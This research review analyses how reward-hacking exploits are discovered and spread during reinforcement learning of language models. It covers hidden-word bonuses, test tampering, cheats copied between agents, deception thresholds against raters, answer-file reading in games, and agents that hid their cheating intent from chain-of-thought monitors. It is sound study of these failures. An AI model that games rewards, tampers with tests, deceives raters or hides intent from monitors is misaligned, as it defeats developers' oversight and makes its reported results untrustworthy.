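Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) reports exploits that spread from much lower starting rates. The company trained a one-billion-parameter language model to write stories about an ancient forest, and secretly rewarded it for including a particular word. "Midnight" started in 1.56 per cent of stories and reached half of them in 18 steps. "Copper" started at 0.31 per cent and took 45 steps to reach half. "Tuesday" started at 0.16 per cent and was in 47.7 per cent of stories by step 100.

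With 128 responses per step, the exposure of "Tuesday" was about 0.2, roughly a tenth of the lowest exposure that led to a take-off in the main mathematics runs. At its initial rate, it would have appeared only about 20 times in the whole run. The learning rate, which controls the size of each update, was 100 times higher than in the mathematics experiments, so each reward probably had a much larger effect. The number of rewards needed for an exploit to take off depends on the training set-up. Deng and colleagues likewise found that hacking could begin at very different times when the same starting policy was trained with different recipes.

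Prime Intellect concludes that there is no "rarity floor", and that rare exploits only take longer to learn. That is fair for exploits the policy does sample, but "Tuesday" was not especially rare compared with the exploits at issue here. An exploit with a p of one in a million would probably never appear among the 12,800 responses of such a run, so the policy would have nothing to learn from. The starting rates are also rough. They all match counts out of 640 stories, which would mean that "Tuesday" appeared only once. In that case, its true rate could have been anywhere between about 0.004 and 0.9 per cent.

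In the same experiment, rewarding one word changed how often the model used others. As "Tuesday" became more common, the share of stories containing "iron", which was not rewarded, rose by 20 percentage points, apparently because the model had switched to a different kind of story. A policy gradient reinforces only what the policy samples, but all of the policy's behaviour depends on the same network. Reinforcing one behaviour could therefore make a related exploit common enough to discover.

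Prime Intellect also varied the difficulty of the main task, this time using "silver" as the hidden word and giving the model a list of rules to follow. The word spread fastest, in 38 steps, when the model earned reward for the task only if it satisfied every rule at once, which it almost never did. It took 47 steps when the only rule was one the model always followed, and 77 when the model could improve gradually on seven rules.

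In the mathematics experiments, easy problems kept exploits from spreading because an empty answer earned the same reward as a correct one, so the exploit added little when most answers were correct. The 47-step result differs because the hidden word earned a bonus on top of the task reward. When every response already followed the rule, only the bonus distinguished one response from another. Whether an easy task protects against an exploit therefore depends on whether the exploit's reward replaces the reward for doing the task or adds to it.

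### Exploits that accompany good or bad work

A bonus can also take much longer to spread if the responses that earn it tend to be bad. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, using a testbed called CHERRL. One judge scored each response for quality, and another added half a point if the response had a certain feature, such as self-praise. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on two tasks, answering health questions and following detailed instructions, and tried four features on each.

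For each run that led to hacking, they used the first 60 steps to calculate an odds ratio, which is the odds that a successful response has the feature divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one does. For instance, if 5 per cent of successful responses and 9 per cent of unsuccessful ones contain self-praise, the odds ratio is (5/95)/(9/91), or 0.53. They dated the start of hacking to the step at which the bonus had clearly raised the average score and the feature had become common among the top-scoring responses.

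| Task | Feature that earned the bonus | Odds ratio | Onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health questions | Warm or polite phrases | 1.02 | step 68 |
| Health questions | Particular words | 0.91 | step 91 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | step 116 |
| Instructions | A fixed format | 0.86 | step 301 |
| Health questions | Self-praise | 0.57 | step 460 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | step 478 |
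| Instructions | Warm or polite phrases | – | none |
| Health questions | A fixed format | – | none |

Features that accompanied poor responses took longer to spread. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on the task reinforces features that accompany good responses and suppresses those that don't. A self-praising response may gain half a point for the praise but lose some of it because the rest of the response is poor. The pattern held when the researchers made the bonus smaller or larger.

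This evidence is only suggestive, because there were just six runs. The rank correlation between odds ratio and onset is −0.83, and a correlation at least that strong would occur by chance about 6 per cent of the time. The odds ratio also leaves out how common a feature was to begin with, which mattered a great deal in the mathematics experiments. Wang and colleagues suspect that hacking didn't emerge in two of the runs because the model hardly ever produced those features on those tasks. If so, rarity prevented the exploit for the whole of training, though a longer run might still have found it.

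The model also had trouble producing the fixed format. When the researchers asked directly for each feature, it produced the format correctly only 66 per cent of the time, compared with at least 95 per cent for the others. After onset, the format spread much more slowly than the other features, and changing the size of the bonus barely affected how fast it spread.

### What the model already knows

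In all these experiments, the outcome depended heavily on the exploit's starting rate. Earlier training can unintentionally raise that rate. In *Countdown-Code*, a model has to reach a target number by combining a set of numbers with arithmetic. It can edit both the file that states the problem and the file that tests the answer, so it can cheat by changing the target or by making the test always pass. Only two of eight models learned to cheat when trained with reinforcement learning alone.

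They then fine-tuned models on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini before reinforcement learning. Nobody had told o4-mini to cheat, but it sometimes did when it couldn't solve a problem. The researchers followed common practice and kept every solution that passed the tests, so about 1.2 per cent of the examples were cheats. At first, the fine-tuned models still almost never cheated. But after reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B, which had not learned to cheat without the fine-tuning examples, cheated on 96 per cent of problems. When the researchers removed the cheats from its fine-tuning data and repeated the training, cheating stayed close to zero.

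This is the clearest evidence that a small number of examples can decide whether reinforcement learning finds an exploit. But Llama 3.1 8B hardly ever cheated, even after seeing the same examples. In a further test on three smaller models, the researchers always used 2,000 examples, of which 5, 10 or 20 per cent were cheats. Cheating was slowest to appear with 5 per cent.

The examples also seem to have affected which exploit a model used. After fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B almost always tampered with the test, as o4-mini sometimes had. Qwen2.5-3B, one of the two models that learned to cheat unaided, instead changed the target to a number it could reach.

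Giving a model enough information to work out an exploit may have much less effect. In *Investigating reward hacking*, the research group EleutherAI used reinforcement learning to train Qwen 3 models on about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of flaw in the scoring. Each problem came with a hint about its flaw. The models learned to use the flaws very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits.

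Fine-tuning experiments suggest that Qwen 3 32B used fewer exploits than GPT-OSS 20B because it was far less likely to try, not because it was less able to find them. After training on 13 kinds of exploit, each model found about 35 per cent of the exploits of 13 other kinds when the prompt asked for them. Without that request, GPT-OSS still used about 25 per cent of them and Qwen less than 5 per cent.

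A model can also find an exploit by accident. In a follow-up, EleutherAI fine-tuned GPT-OSS 20B on some kinds of exploit and repeatedly tested it on others. The rate of successful exploits rose from about 0.03 per cent at the first check to 61 per cent. At an early check, the model's written reasoning for 35 of the 56 successful exploits contained no words such as "cheat" or "bypass". Later, this was true of only a sixth of successful exploits. The early exploits looked accidental, and the model seemed to use them deliberately only after further training. If reinforcement learning works the same way, which this experiment didn't test, a policy can begin to learn an exploit before it reasons about how to fool the scorer.

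Training a model on documents that discuss reward hacking without demonstrating it can also make reward hacking more or less common. Hu, Wright and colleagues found this in preliminary work, *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, using documents that discussed reward hacking by Claude, Anthropic's language model. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues deliberately gave models knowledge of exploits through documents or prompts, so their experiments are poor evidence about how often a model would come up with those exploits unaided.

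Warning a model against an exploit may help it find the exploit sooner. When Prime Intellect rewarded a model for using the hidden word "silver", use of the word began to rise sharply at step 64 without extra instructions, but at step 41 when the prompt told the model not to write about metals or metallic colours. A larger model showed the same pattern, with the rise starting at step 66 without the instruction and step 53 with it. The differences could be partly luck, but Prime Intellect plausibly suggests that mentioning metals at all makes a small model more likely to write "silver".

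## When a discovered exploit takes over

According to the Dominance premise, an exploit displaces the intended solution once it has earned its reward. Earlier experiments include exceptions, such as empty answers that a judge accepted but that never spread. A policy with only two behaviours is enough to work out when an exploit should take over and how long that should take.

### Two equations for takeover

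Suppose a policy produces an exploit with probability p and the intended solution the rest of the time, and the exploit earns D more reward on average. The policy's average reward is the average reward for the intended solution plus pD. We can track the exploit by its log-odds, x = ln(p/(1 − p)), which reach zero at takeover, when p is one half.

Plain policy gradient changes x in proportion to the effect of x on the average reward. A small change in x changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, so

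dx/dt = D p(1 − p),

where t is training time, in units that absorb the learning rate. For a rare exploit the right-hand side is about Dp, because the algorithm can reinforce the exploit only in the fraction p of attempts that contain it. Solving the equation gives

takeover time = [1/p − 1/(1 − p) + 2 ln((1 − p)/p)] / D,

which is roughly 1/(Dp) when p is small.

Some other update rules raise the log-odds at a constant rate however rare the behaviour is. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, compare policy gradient with a rule of this kind from evolutionary game theory. In replicator dynamics, a behaviour's share of a population grows at a rate equal to that share multiplied by the behaviour's payoff advantage over the average. With two behaviours this means dp/dt = D p(1 − p), so dx/dt = D and

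takeover time = ln((1 − p)/p) / D,

or about ln(1/p)/D for a rare exploit. With D = 1, the two equations give these times:

| Starting p | Plain policy gradient | Constant rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 108 | 4.6 |
| 0.01% | 10,017 | 9.2 |

The columns can use different time units, so only comparisons within a column mean much. Making the exploit 100 times rarer multiplies the wait by about 93 under plain policy gradient but only doubles it under the rule in the second column. An evolutionary algorithm in which better candidates leave proportionally more offspring behaves like that rule, because the descendants of a single exploiter multiply every generation.

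Under plain policy gradient, a policy that starts with an exploit rate of 0.01 per cent spends 99 per cent of the time before takeover reaching 1 per cent. A plot of the exploit rate would show an almost flat line and then a sudden jump, although the equation is smooth.

Language models mostly train with policy gradients, and in the mathematics experiments of Lyu and colleagues, the time to take-off was roughly inversely proportional to exposure. Prime Intellect's experiments with rewarding hidden words fit this pattern less well. The word "forgotten" appeared in 7.81 per cent of stories at the start and reached half of them in 11 steps, while "copper" started at 0.31 per cent and took 45 steps, about four times as long. Under plain policy gradient, "copper" should have taken 20 times as long as "forgotten", and with a constant rise in log-odds it should have taken 2.3 times as long.

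GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, which could explain a result in between. If the group is large and only the exploit earns extra reward, that standard deviation is D√(p(1 − p)), so the upward push becomes √(p(1 − p)). The takeover time then grows as 1/√p and no longer depends on D. This would make the wait for "copper" 5.7 times as long, which is closer, though the starting rate for "copper" is probably based on two stories out of 640. With groups of eight, most contain no example of a very rare exploit, so the wait is again proportional to 1/p.

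Hennes and colleagues also show that policy gradient adapts slowly when payoffs change. Their learner plays a coin-matching game against an opponent who switches from heads to tails after 40 per cent of the rounds. By then the learner has almost stopped choosing tails, so it has few chances to learn that tails now wins. A policy that has trained for a long time on the intended solution may be just as slow to adopt an exploit that only later becomes worthwhile.

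### When the exploit pays no more

If D is zero, neither equation changes p. This happens when the model's date programs honestly pass all 20 tests, since the lookup table can't score any higher.

In the coding experiments of Deng and colleagues, a program earned half a point for compiling and three more for passing either the real tests or the weaker check that the loophole exposed. A successful exploit therefore earned the same reward as a correct solution. But D is the exploit's average reward minus the average for all honest attempts, including those that fail. If all the programs compile, the exploit always works and a share c of honest attempts are correct, then D = 3(1 − c). D is zero on a problem where every honest attempt is correct and 2.7 on one where a tenth are. Exploits had the same kind of advantage on hard problems in the mathematics experiments, which let them spread.

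An exploit can also become more common relative to correct answers when both earn the same reward. Suppose a policy's answers are 1 per cent correct, 3 per cent exploits and 96 per cent failures, and that each kind has its own adjustable log-probability score. The verifier rewards correct answers and exploits equally. Policy gradient raises the score of each rewarded behaviour in proportion to how often it occurs, so the exploit's score rises three times as fast at first, and the gap between the two scores widens. By the time 95 per cent of answers pass, exploits make up about 98 per cent of the passing answers. If the policy had started with 3 per cent correct answers and 1 per cent exploits, about 98 per cent of the passing answers would have been correct at that point.

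Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive a general condition for this kind of drift. Let s_G, s_H and s_N be the directions in which the network's parameters must move to make correct answers, exploits and rejected answers more likely, and let q be the exploits' share of accepted answers. That share grows if and only if

(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0.

The first term is positive when the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour exploits over correct answers. The second term grows with q, so an exploit that is already common tends to become more common. In the example with separate scores, the condition reduces to q > ½. In a real network all the answers share parameters, so the tipping point could be higher or lower than ½.

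The proof leaves out sampling noise, which matters most when an exploit is rare. But Moya and colleagues also trained a language model against a faulty verifier, and the model's reward rose while its correctness fell. So a developer can't assume an exploit won't take over just because it earns no more than a correct answer.

### When failed exploits are punished

D can also be negative, because exploits sometimes fail and the failure can be costly. A worked example from 2023 concerns a model that human raters score from 1 to 7. A typical good answer gets 6, a deceptive answer gets 6.5 if the rater doesn't notice, and a deceptive answer gets 1 if the rater does. If the deception succeeds with probability s, its average advantage is

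D = 6.5s + 1(1 − s) − 6 = 5.5s − 5.

Deception earns more expected reward than honesty only when s is above 10/11, or about 91 per cent. The best policy therefore changes from never deceiving at a 90 per cent success rate to always deceiving at 92 per cent. A small gain in ability could turn an honest model into one that deceives constantly, without any warning in its earlier record.

The threshold depends on how good the honest answers are. If they typically scored 5, deception would score higher on average only if it succeeded more than 73 per cent of the time. The threshold therefore rises as the model improves at the task, but the model gets closer to it by improving at deception.

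The switch would also be less abrupt if success rates varied between questions. Suppose they are spread evenly over a range of 20 percentage points and the model can tell which questions have higher rates. If the average is 80 per cent, deception increases expected reward on no questions. At 85 per cent it does so on about a fifth of them, and at 90 per cent on almost half. The change is still rapid, but a developer who tested many questions would have some chance of noticing it early.

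This analysis describes the policy that would earn the most reward, but training may take a long time to reach it. At a success rate of 92 per cent, D is only 0.06, compared with 0.5 for deception that never fails, so takeover is about eight times slower under both equations. Training also makes deception rarer while the success rate is below the threshold, so a model that crosses the threshold late in training may by then hardly ever attempt deception.

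*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) tested a payoff threshold where the honest answer is the risky one. In one task, a model had to judge whether a Python function was correct. Answering "correct" always earned b, even when the function had a bug. Answering "buggy" earned r, but only if the model also gave an input on which the function failed. If the model's counterexamples work with probability s, then for a buggy function the honest answer has the higher expected reward when sr/b is above 1.

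The experimenters measured the success rate s before training, then tried payoffs that put sr/b above and below the threshold of 1. They did this in seven conditions across two code models, four versions of a logic task and a set of school mathematics problems. No run with sr/b above 1 ended with the model bluffing almost all the time. Runs below 1 collapsed into bluffing unless the model's counterexamples or proofs improved quickly enough. On one logic task with sr/b at 0.95, all four runs fell towards bluffing and then recovered to between 68 and 85 per cent honesty. When the experimenters instead rewarded honest answers at random with probability s, better answers did not earn more reward, and all four runs collapsed into bluffing.

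The threshold therefore predicted where training ended up, but not the path it took. In code models just above the threshold, honesty first fell almost to zero and then rose again, so an exploit can apparently take over temporarily. Bottman and Oblomkov attribute the drop to training on correct functions, which rewards the same verdict as the bluff. Once the model's answers on those functions had settled, training on them stopped changing its behavior, and the payoffs on buggy functions determined the outcome.

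Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two models on programming problems where they could rewrite the tests. For about the first ten steps, the models tried to rewrite the tests and failed. They then mostly went back to solving the problems until about step 25, so a developer who stopped watching at step 20 would have concluded that training had removed the behaviour. After that, the models started to replace the tests with print statements, which always pass, and this exploit dominated the rest of training. Failed rewrites earned no reward, so D was positive only once the models had a version that worked. The sequence was the same in five repetitions with each model.

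If a developer punishes exploits through occasional audits, both audit frequency and the average penalty matter. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) compares penalties of 50 applied in 2 per cent of cases, 20 in 5 per cent and 5 in 20 per cent. All three deduct one point on average from a cheating policy, so D is the same, but each tenfold increase in audit frequency raised the policy's win rate with a judge by 3.9 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 1.6 to 6.5.

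One possible reason is that a policy can learn an exploit before it is penalised. The chance that ten attempts all go unaudited is 82 per cent if audits cover 2 per cent of attempts, but only 11 per cent if they cover 20 per cent. The effect in the experiment was small, though, and large, infrequent penalties still worked nearly as well.

### Takeover in 325 training runs

The equations leave out much of what happens when one network trains on hundreds of problems at once. Deng and colleagues recorded 325 training runs and more than 19 million rollouts, using two Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. In most runs, the prompt mentioned a testing function without showing it, and the model could cheat by writing its own. In the rest, the model could cheat by hard-coding answers to the examples in the prompt.

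They found that the initial hacking rate did not determine when takeover happened. This need not contradict either equation, because both hold D and the learning rate fixed, while the runs varied the problems, their order, the number of rollouts and the size of the updates. Runs of the larger model at less than half the usual learning rate apparently finished without any takeover.

With more rollouts per problem, the exploit took over sooner. An exploit with p = 1 per cent appears in 15 per cent of groups of 16 rollouts and 47 per cent of groups of 64, so larger groups give the algorithm many more chances to compare it with honest attempts. This is the clearest case so far in which a larger search budget speeds up Dominance as well as Discovery.

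The order of the problems mattered about as much. Deng and colleagues used their simulator to pick four promising orders and trained models on them. Takeover came 96.6 per cent later on average than with four simpler orders of the same problems, and the models wrote correct code slightly more often before that point. Starting with the easy problems, a common practice, led to one of the earlier takeovers. The researchers suggest that this leaves the hard problems together at the end, where few correct answers compete with the exploit.

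Exploits also spread from one problem to another. In the hard-coding runs, the most common way to pass the examples without solving the problem was to write an ordinary wrong program. Plain hard-coding earned the same reward and was much rarer at first, but it eventually dominated training. The simulator's estimates suggest this was because the rollouts that did most to spread hacking to other problems were ones that returned fixed answers or took a similar shortcut. A habit of copying out the expected answers works on problems about both grids and strings, whereas a faulty algorithm for colouring a grid is no use on a problem about strings.

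Luck also played a large part. Between two sets of five runs with the same model, problems and settings, the median takeover step differed by about 24 per cent on average. The simulator, which was given data from only ten runs of the smaller model, came within 11 per cent. It is probably less noisy because it can repeat each run 100 times.

Takeover in these experiments differed slightly from earning most of the reward by cheating because, in the runs where models could write their own tests, hacks included failed attempts to cheat and correct solutions accompanied by a test that was too weak. Some runs may therefore have passed the halfway mark before successful exploits made up half of the attempts.

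### Larger and more realistic training

An exploit that works in every training environment should take over especially fast, since each environment reinforces it. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes two such exploits that spread across OpenAI's coding environments, neither of which depended on the problem the agent was supposed to solve. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other raised an exception that made the testing software skip them.

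The researchers also tried penalising the agent when a monitor found signs of cheating in its written reasoning. Under strong optimisation, the agent kept cheating but stopped revealing its intention. The penalty makes D negative only for exploits that the monitor detects, so training can favour a version that the monitor misses.

A team led by Pin-Yu Chen at IBM measured how long it took an exploit to go from first appearing to becoming a model's default strategy. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes the four training games the team used, each with a deliberate loophole. In one, models graded their own answers and faced occasional audits. They first made false claims of success by chance, earned reward for them and made them more often, until they claimed to be right whether or not they were. In another, the score for a summary depended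 on how many words it shared with a reference text. Chasing word overlap increased reward from the first step, so models didn't have to discover the exploit first.

Exploits became established in almost all of the games and models, which supports Dominance under the conditions the team created. But the team designed every loophole to earn more reward than honest work, so D was positive from the start. The results don't show how often ordinary training environments have such loopholes.

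The reinforcement learning that produced OpenAI's o3 is a useful comparison because nobody had planted exploits in it. OpenAI's *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight* (2026) examines a part of this training that preceded any safety training. The model increasingly reasoned about how its work would be graded, and it sometimes searched its surroundings for a grader. In alignment tests, the share of responses in which it said it was probably being tested rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. Yet the observed rate of successful reward hacking across all the training environments stayed very low.

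Thinking about the reward is clearly not enough for an exploit to take over. The environments may have had few loopholes that raised the reward, or the model may have been bad at using them. A low average can also hide a few environments where exploits are common, and the finished o3 cheated in every run of one of METR's tasks. The observation counts against a strong form of Dominance, in which any capable model that considers the score soon comes to rely on exploiting it. But it is little evidence of whether an exploit takes over once the model has found it and can use it reliably.

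Even a known loophole can spread slowly. The gap between the rewards from a flawed scorer and a secure one is a rough measure of hacking. In an example training run from EleutherAI, this gap grew about a fifth as fast as the reward itself, and the model improved mainly by writing better programs. Some of the gap came from genuine attempts with bugs that the flawed scorer missed, so exploits probably grew even more slowly.

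### One discovery, many agents

In the mathematics experiments, the judge had to reward an exploit hundreds of times before it spread. Agents that can read each other's work may need only one example, because once one agent finds an exploit, the rest can copy it without further training.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass, and instructions not to cheat on the tests. When agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94 per cent of agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted then cheated themselves, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

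Agents in those teams saw a cheat only if a teammate had already cheated, so some of the difference could arise because cheating is more likely on some problems. Vaid dealt with this by planting the records of cheating. One planted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44 to 96 per cent for gpt-5.6-luna and from 9 to 86 per cent for the older GPT-4.1. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials and never copied the cheat, although it could easily have done so.

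An accepted cheat gives other agents a working method and also suggests that cheating is allowed. The second effect seems substantial. When Vaid told single agents only that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 out of 68 cheated without having seen an example. Rejecting cheats reduced cheating but did not stop it. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34 per cent of the agents who then saw one still cheated.

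Warnings also worked better when they came early. If an honest agent pointed out the faulty test and the rule before anyone had marked the cheat as accepted, 20 per cent of agents cheated. If the same warning came afterwards, the rate stayed at 82 per cent. Another test used networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours and nothing carried a label. After three further rounds, cheating reached 30 per cent if the honest agents stayed silent and 12 per cent if they posted warnings.

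*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes something similar outside controlled experiments, among OpenAI agents that had used a shared message board to coordinate.

Copying was as attractive as it could be because an honest program could not pass the faulty test. Whether agents kept cheating also depended on what they could still see. Within one conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32 per cent of those that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. When the networks of 256 moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Reinforcement learning stores an exploit in the model's parameters, so clearing the record would not remove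 it.

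## Comparing weaker and stronger learners

If a weak learner never uses an exploit and a stronger one uses it constantly, rarity is only one possible explanation. In the date example, a weak model might submit only honest programs because it has never written a lookup table. It might instead write tables that always crash. Or its honest programs might already pass all 20 tests, so a working table would not increase its reward.

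Among models that don't use the exploit, rarity is the reason only for the one that has never written a table. A developer can often find out what is stopping a model from using the exploit by describing it in the prompt.

| Why the model doesn't use the table | If the prompt describes the table | If the model makes many more attempts |
|---|---|---|
| It has never tried one | It writes a table and scores 20 | A table eventually turns up and scores 20 |
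| It can't make one work | It writes tables that crash | Tables turn up, but nearly all of them crash |
| It gains nothing from one | It writes a table that only ties with its honest programs | Tables turn up but have no advantage in training |

More attempts mainly help a model find rare exploits. Greater ability helps a model build the table, but it also improves the model's honest programs. A stronger model may therefore exploit the reward either more or less than a weaker one, depending on what kept the weaker one from exploiting it.

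EleutherAI ran roughly this test when it compared Qwen 3 32B with GPT-OSS 20B. The results suggested that rarity was the explanation, because Qwen seldom tried exploits until prompted to.

Inability was often a good explanation for why older models didn't exploit their rewards. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, an essay about early reasoning models such as o1 and o3, argues that many of their exploits would have been too difficult for any model from before 2024, even one inclined to attempt them. In one example, METR asked o3 to write a fast program for a calculation on a graphics processor. The scorer ran a reference program first, so o3 wrote code that copied the reference program's answer. The code crashed because of a bug, and o3 fixed it on the next try. A model with the same idea that couldn't fix the bug would have earned nothing, and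 its scores would have looked like those of a model that had never tried to cheat.

The essay discusses the effects of reinforcement learning separately. This training may make models more persistent and more willing to try things that probably won't work, so they would attempt exploits more often even if their ability stayed the same.

### Larger policies in traffic and other simulations

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) made the first systematic comparison of weaker and stronger learners. They wrote nine faulty proxy rewards for four simulations, which covered road traffic, the response to COVID-19, insulin treatment for diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They then used reinforcement learning to train policies on each proxy, and also measured the true reward.

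The main experiments varied the number of parameters in the networks by a factor of between 100 and 10,000. For five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the networks grew. For four of those five, it fell suddenly at a certain size, and the policy's behaviour visibly changed.

The best-known case involves cars joining a highway from a ramp. The designer wants short commutes, but the proxy is the average speed of all the cars. Smaller policies let the cars they controlled merge, which slowed the highway traffic a little. Larger policies kept those cars stopped on the ramp. Suppose there are 18 cars on the highway and two on the ramp. If the two cars merge and every car travels at 20 metres per second, the average is 20. If they stay stopped on the ramp and the other 18 travel at 25, the average rises to 22.5, even though the two stopped cars never complete their commutes.

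The smaller policies behaved well, but they were probably able to carry out the exploit, because stopping a car takes no skill. One of them had a single hidden layer of four units, and even a network that small can represent a rule such as "always brake". It may never have held a car back for long enough to earn the extra reward, or it may have settled early in training on merging. Pan and colleagues don't report how often small policies tried stopping, so we can't tell from their experiment whether the exploit was rare.

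There is also some evidence that this exploit was broad. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between proxy and true reward in different settings, and it was negative only in this one. Changes that increased the average speed therefore tended to make commutes longer, and a policy could probably have reached the exploit through a series of small improvements.

In the COVID-19 simulation, the policy could tighten, relax or keep the current restrictions each day. The proxy counted public health and the economy but left out political damage. Larger policies brought in restrictions earlier, before intensive care units filled up, and so kept both hospital use and the average level of restrictions low. The true reward fell because early restrictions are unpopular. Acting early requires some ability to anticipate an outbreak, which the smaller policies may have lacked. This behaviour is also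 hard to see as cheating, since the larger policies did better on everything the proxy measured.

The same doubt applies to the insulin case. Larger policies gave patients more insulin and reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar. Pan and colleagues defined the true reward as the cost to a patient with little money, at $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin. At those prices, a treatment costs more overall if it uses more than about 4,200 extra units for each visit it prevents. A richer patient might well prefer the larger policy, so the count of five failures out of nine depends partly on whose preferences the researchers chose as the true objective.

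### Other ways to make a policy stronger

Pan and colleagues varied three other things that can make a policy stronger, including training time. In Riverraid, the true reward was for staying alive while flying smoothly, and one proxy gave too little weight to smoothness. The two rewards rose together at first, but the true reward fell with further training. Longer training is the closest thing in the study to a larger search budget, though it also makes the policy a better player. Larger networks caused no such fall with what appears to be the same proxy, so whether a stronger policy does worse on the true reward depends on how it was made stronger.

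The experiment in the traffic simulation varied how coarsely the policy's chosen acceleration was rounded. Finer control left the proxy reward about the same and lowered the true reward. In the COVID-19 simulation, more testing gave the policy better information about infections, and again the proxy reward hardly changed while the true reward fell slightly. The argument about rare exploits doesn't explain these two results well, because a policy that had found a more rewarding exploit should have gotten more proxy reward.

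The exploit most like the ones in the argument occurred in a different Riverraid experiment, where the proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger policies generally flew better and survived longer, which also raised the ordinary game score. But some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the simulation kept running, so they survived without flying. Pan and colleagues don't link this bug to larger networks.

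Different exploits in the same game can have different obstacles. OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents learned to push a ramp through a wall, but they also had a much simpler exploit. Pan and colleagues mention that the hiders learned to run away from the seekers endlessly if there was no penalty for leaving the play area. Any agent that can move can run away, and a penalty removes the gain from doing so. The ramp trick needed a precise angle, so an agent might not have found it for a long time. If an exploit like this appears only after long training, we can't tell from that alone whether the agents needed more attempts or more skill at moving ramps.

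A sudden change in behaviour can come from a rare exploit that has been spreading unnoticed or, as in the deception example, from a small gain in ability, so we cannot identify the obstacle from a sudden change either.

### Hiding the same exploit in six places

A more direct test of rarity varies how hard the exploit is to find while keeping the model and the task the same. Roth and colleagues did this with Wordle, where the player guesses a five-letter word. They put the answer in a file and ran each of five models 30 times at each of six levels of difficulty.

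At the easiest level, the prompt included the file's location. At the next, the file was among some decoys in the model's starting folder, and the model had to list the folder's contents to see it. The following three levels put the file deeper and added more folders and decoys. At the hardest, the file was also encrypted, with the key in a separate folder.

The exploit rate fell as the file became harder to find. Qwen3.6-plus and Kimi K2.5 opened the file in every run at the easiest level and in none at the other five.

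For these two models, rarity is the most likely explanation. They were willing to open the file, and the file was worth just as much when they had to look for it. Listing a folder takes one command, and Kimi K2.5 could find hidden files. In two-player games in the same study, it read its opponent's leaked instructions in 31 per cent of runs, although the file was inside other folders. The prompt for those games mentioned summaries of earlier matches in the file system, which gave the model a reason to look around.

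The fall from 100 per cent to zero may still overstate the effect of hiding the file. A model whose instructions give the answer's location might reasonably take this as permission to read it. With only 30 runs per level, a model that opened the file 9.5 per cent of the time would have a 5 per cent chance of never opening it. At the hardest level, the model may also have been unable to read the file, since it had to find the key and decrypt it.

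Roth and colleagues also made the tasks themselves harder by cutting the number of guesses in Wordle from six to two, adding disks to the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, and shuffling a sliding-tile puzzle more thoroughly. For most models and games, exploit rates rose as the task got harder. The added difficulty made honest play less likely to win, but it didn't make the exploits easier to find or the models more capable. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, searched the system files for the Wordle word when it had one guess left and estimated that it was unlikely to work out the answer.

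A task that is easy for a strong model may be hard for a weak one. If difficulty drives models to cheat, the weak model would be more likely to cheat on that task, which complicates the argument about rare exploits.

Opening the answer file reliably helped models win, but some of the planted bugs made little difference, apparently because models didn't work out how to use them to win. Roth and colleagues count a run as a hack once the model triggers the exploit, whether or not it wins, so their rates are closer to how often models try to cheat than to how often cheating succeeds.

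Across the 12 models in their main comparison, ability had no strong relationship with exploitation. The correlation between a model's average exploit rate and the share of honest games it won is 0.33, and it drops to 0.08 without Gemma 4 31B, which won the fewest honest games. This measure of ability is imperfect, because if a model cheats mostly on hard games, its remaining honest games are easier.

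### A model and its reinforcement-trained relative

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on longer tasks that involved running commands and editing files, such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. Each task had an honest solution and shortcuts like those in many real test environments. In one task, the agent had to search a 50-megabyte log for certain records, which took about eight steps when done honestly. In one run, o3 found a folder belonging to the grader and copied the answers from it in two steps.

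The most informative comparison is between two DeepSeek models with the same architecture and the same initial training on text. DeepSeek-V3 then learned mainly from examples of good answers and used exploits in 0.6 per cent of runs. DeepSeek-R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning and used them in 13.9 per cent. Thaman's uncertainty ranges are consistent with about 2 exploits for V3 and 38 for R1-Zero in 275 scored runs each, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The separate figures for the four kinds of task are less trustworthy than the totals, because V3 has a rate above zero in each, which two exploits could not produce.

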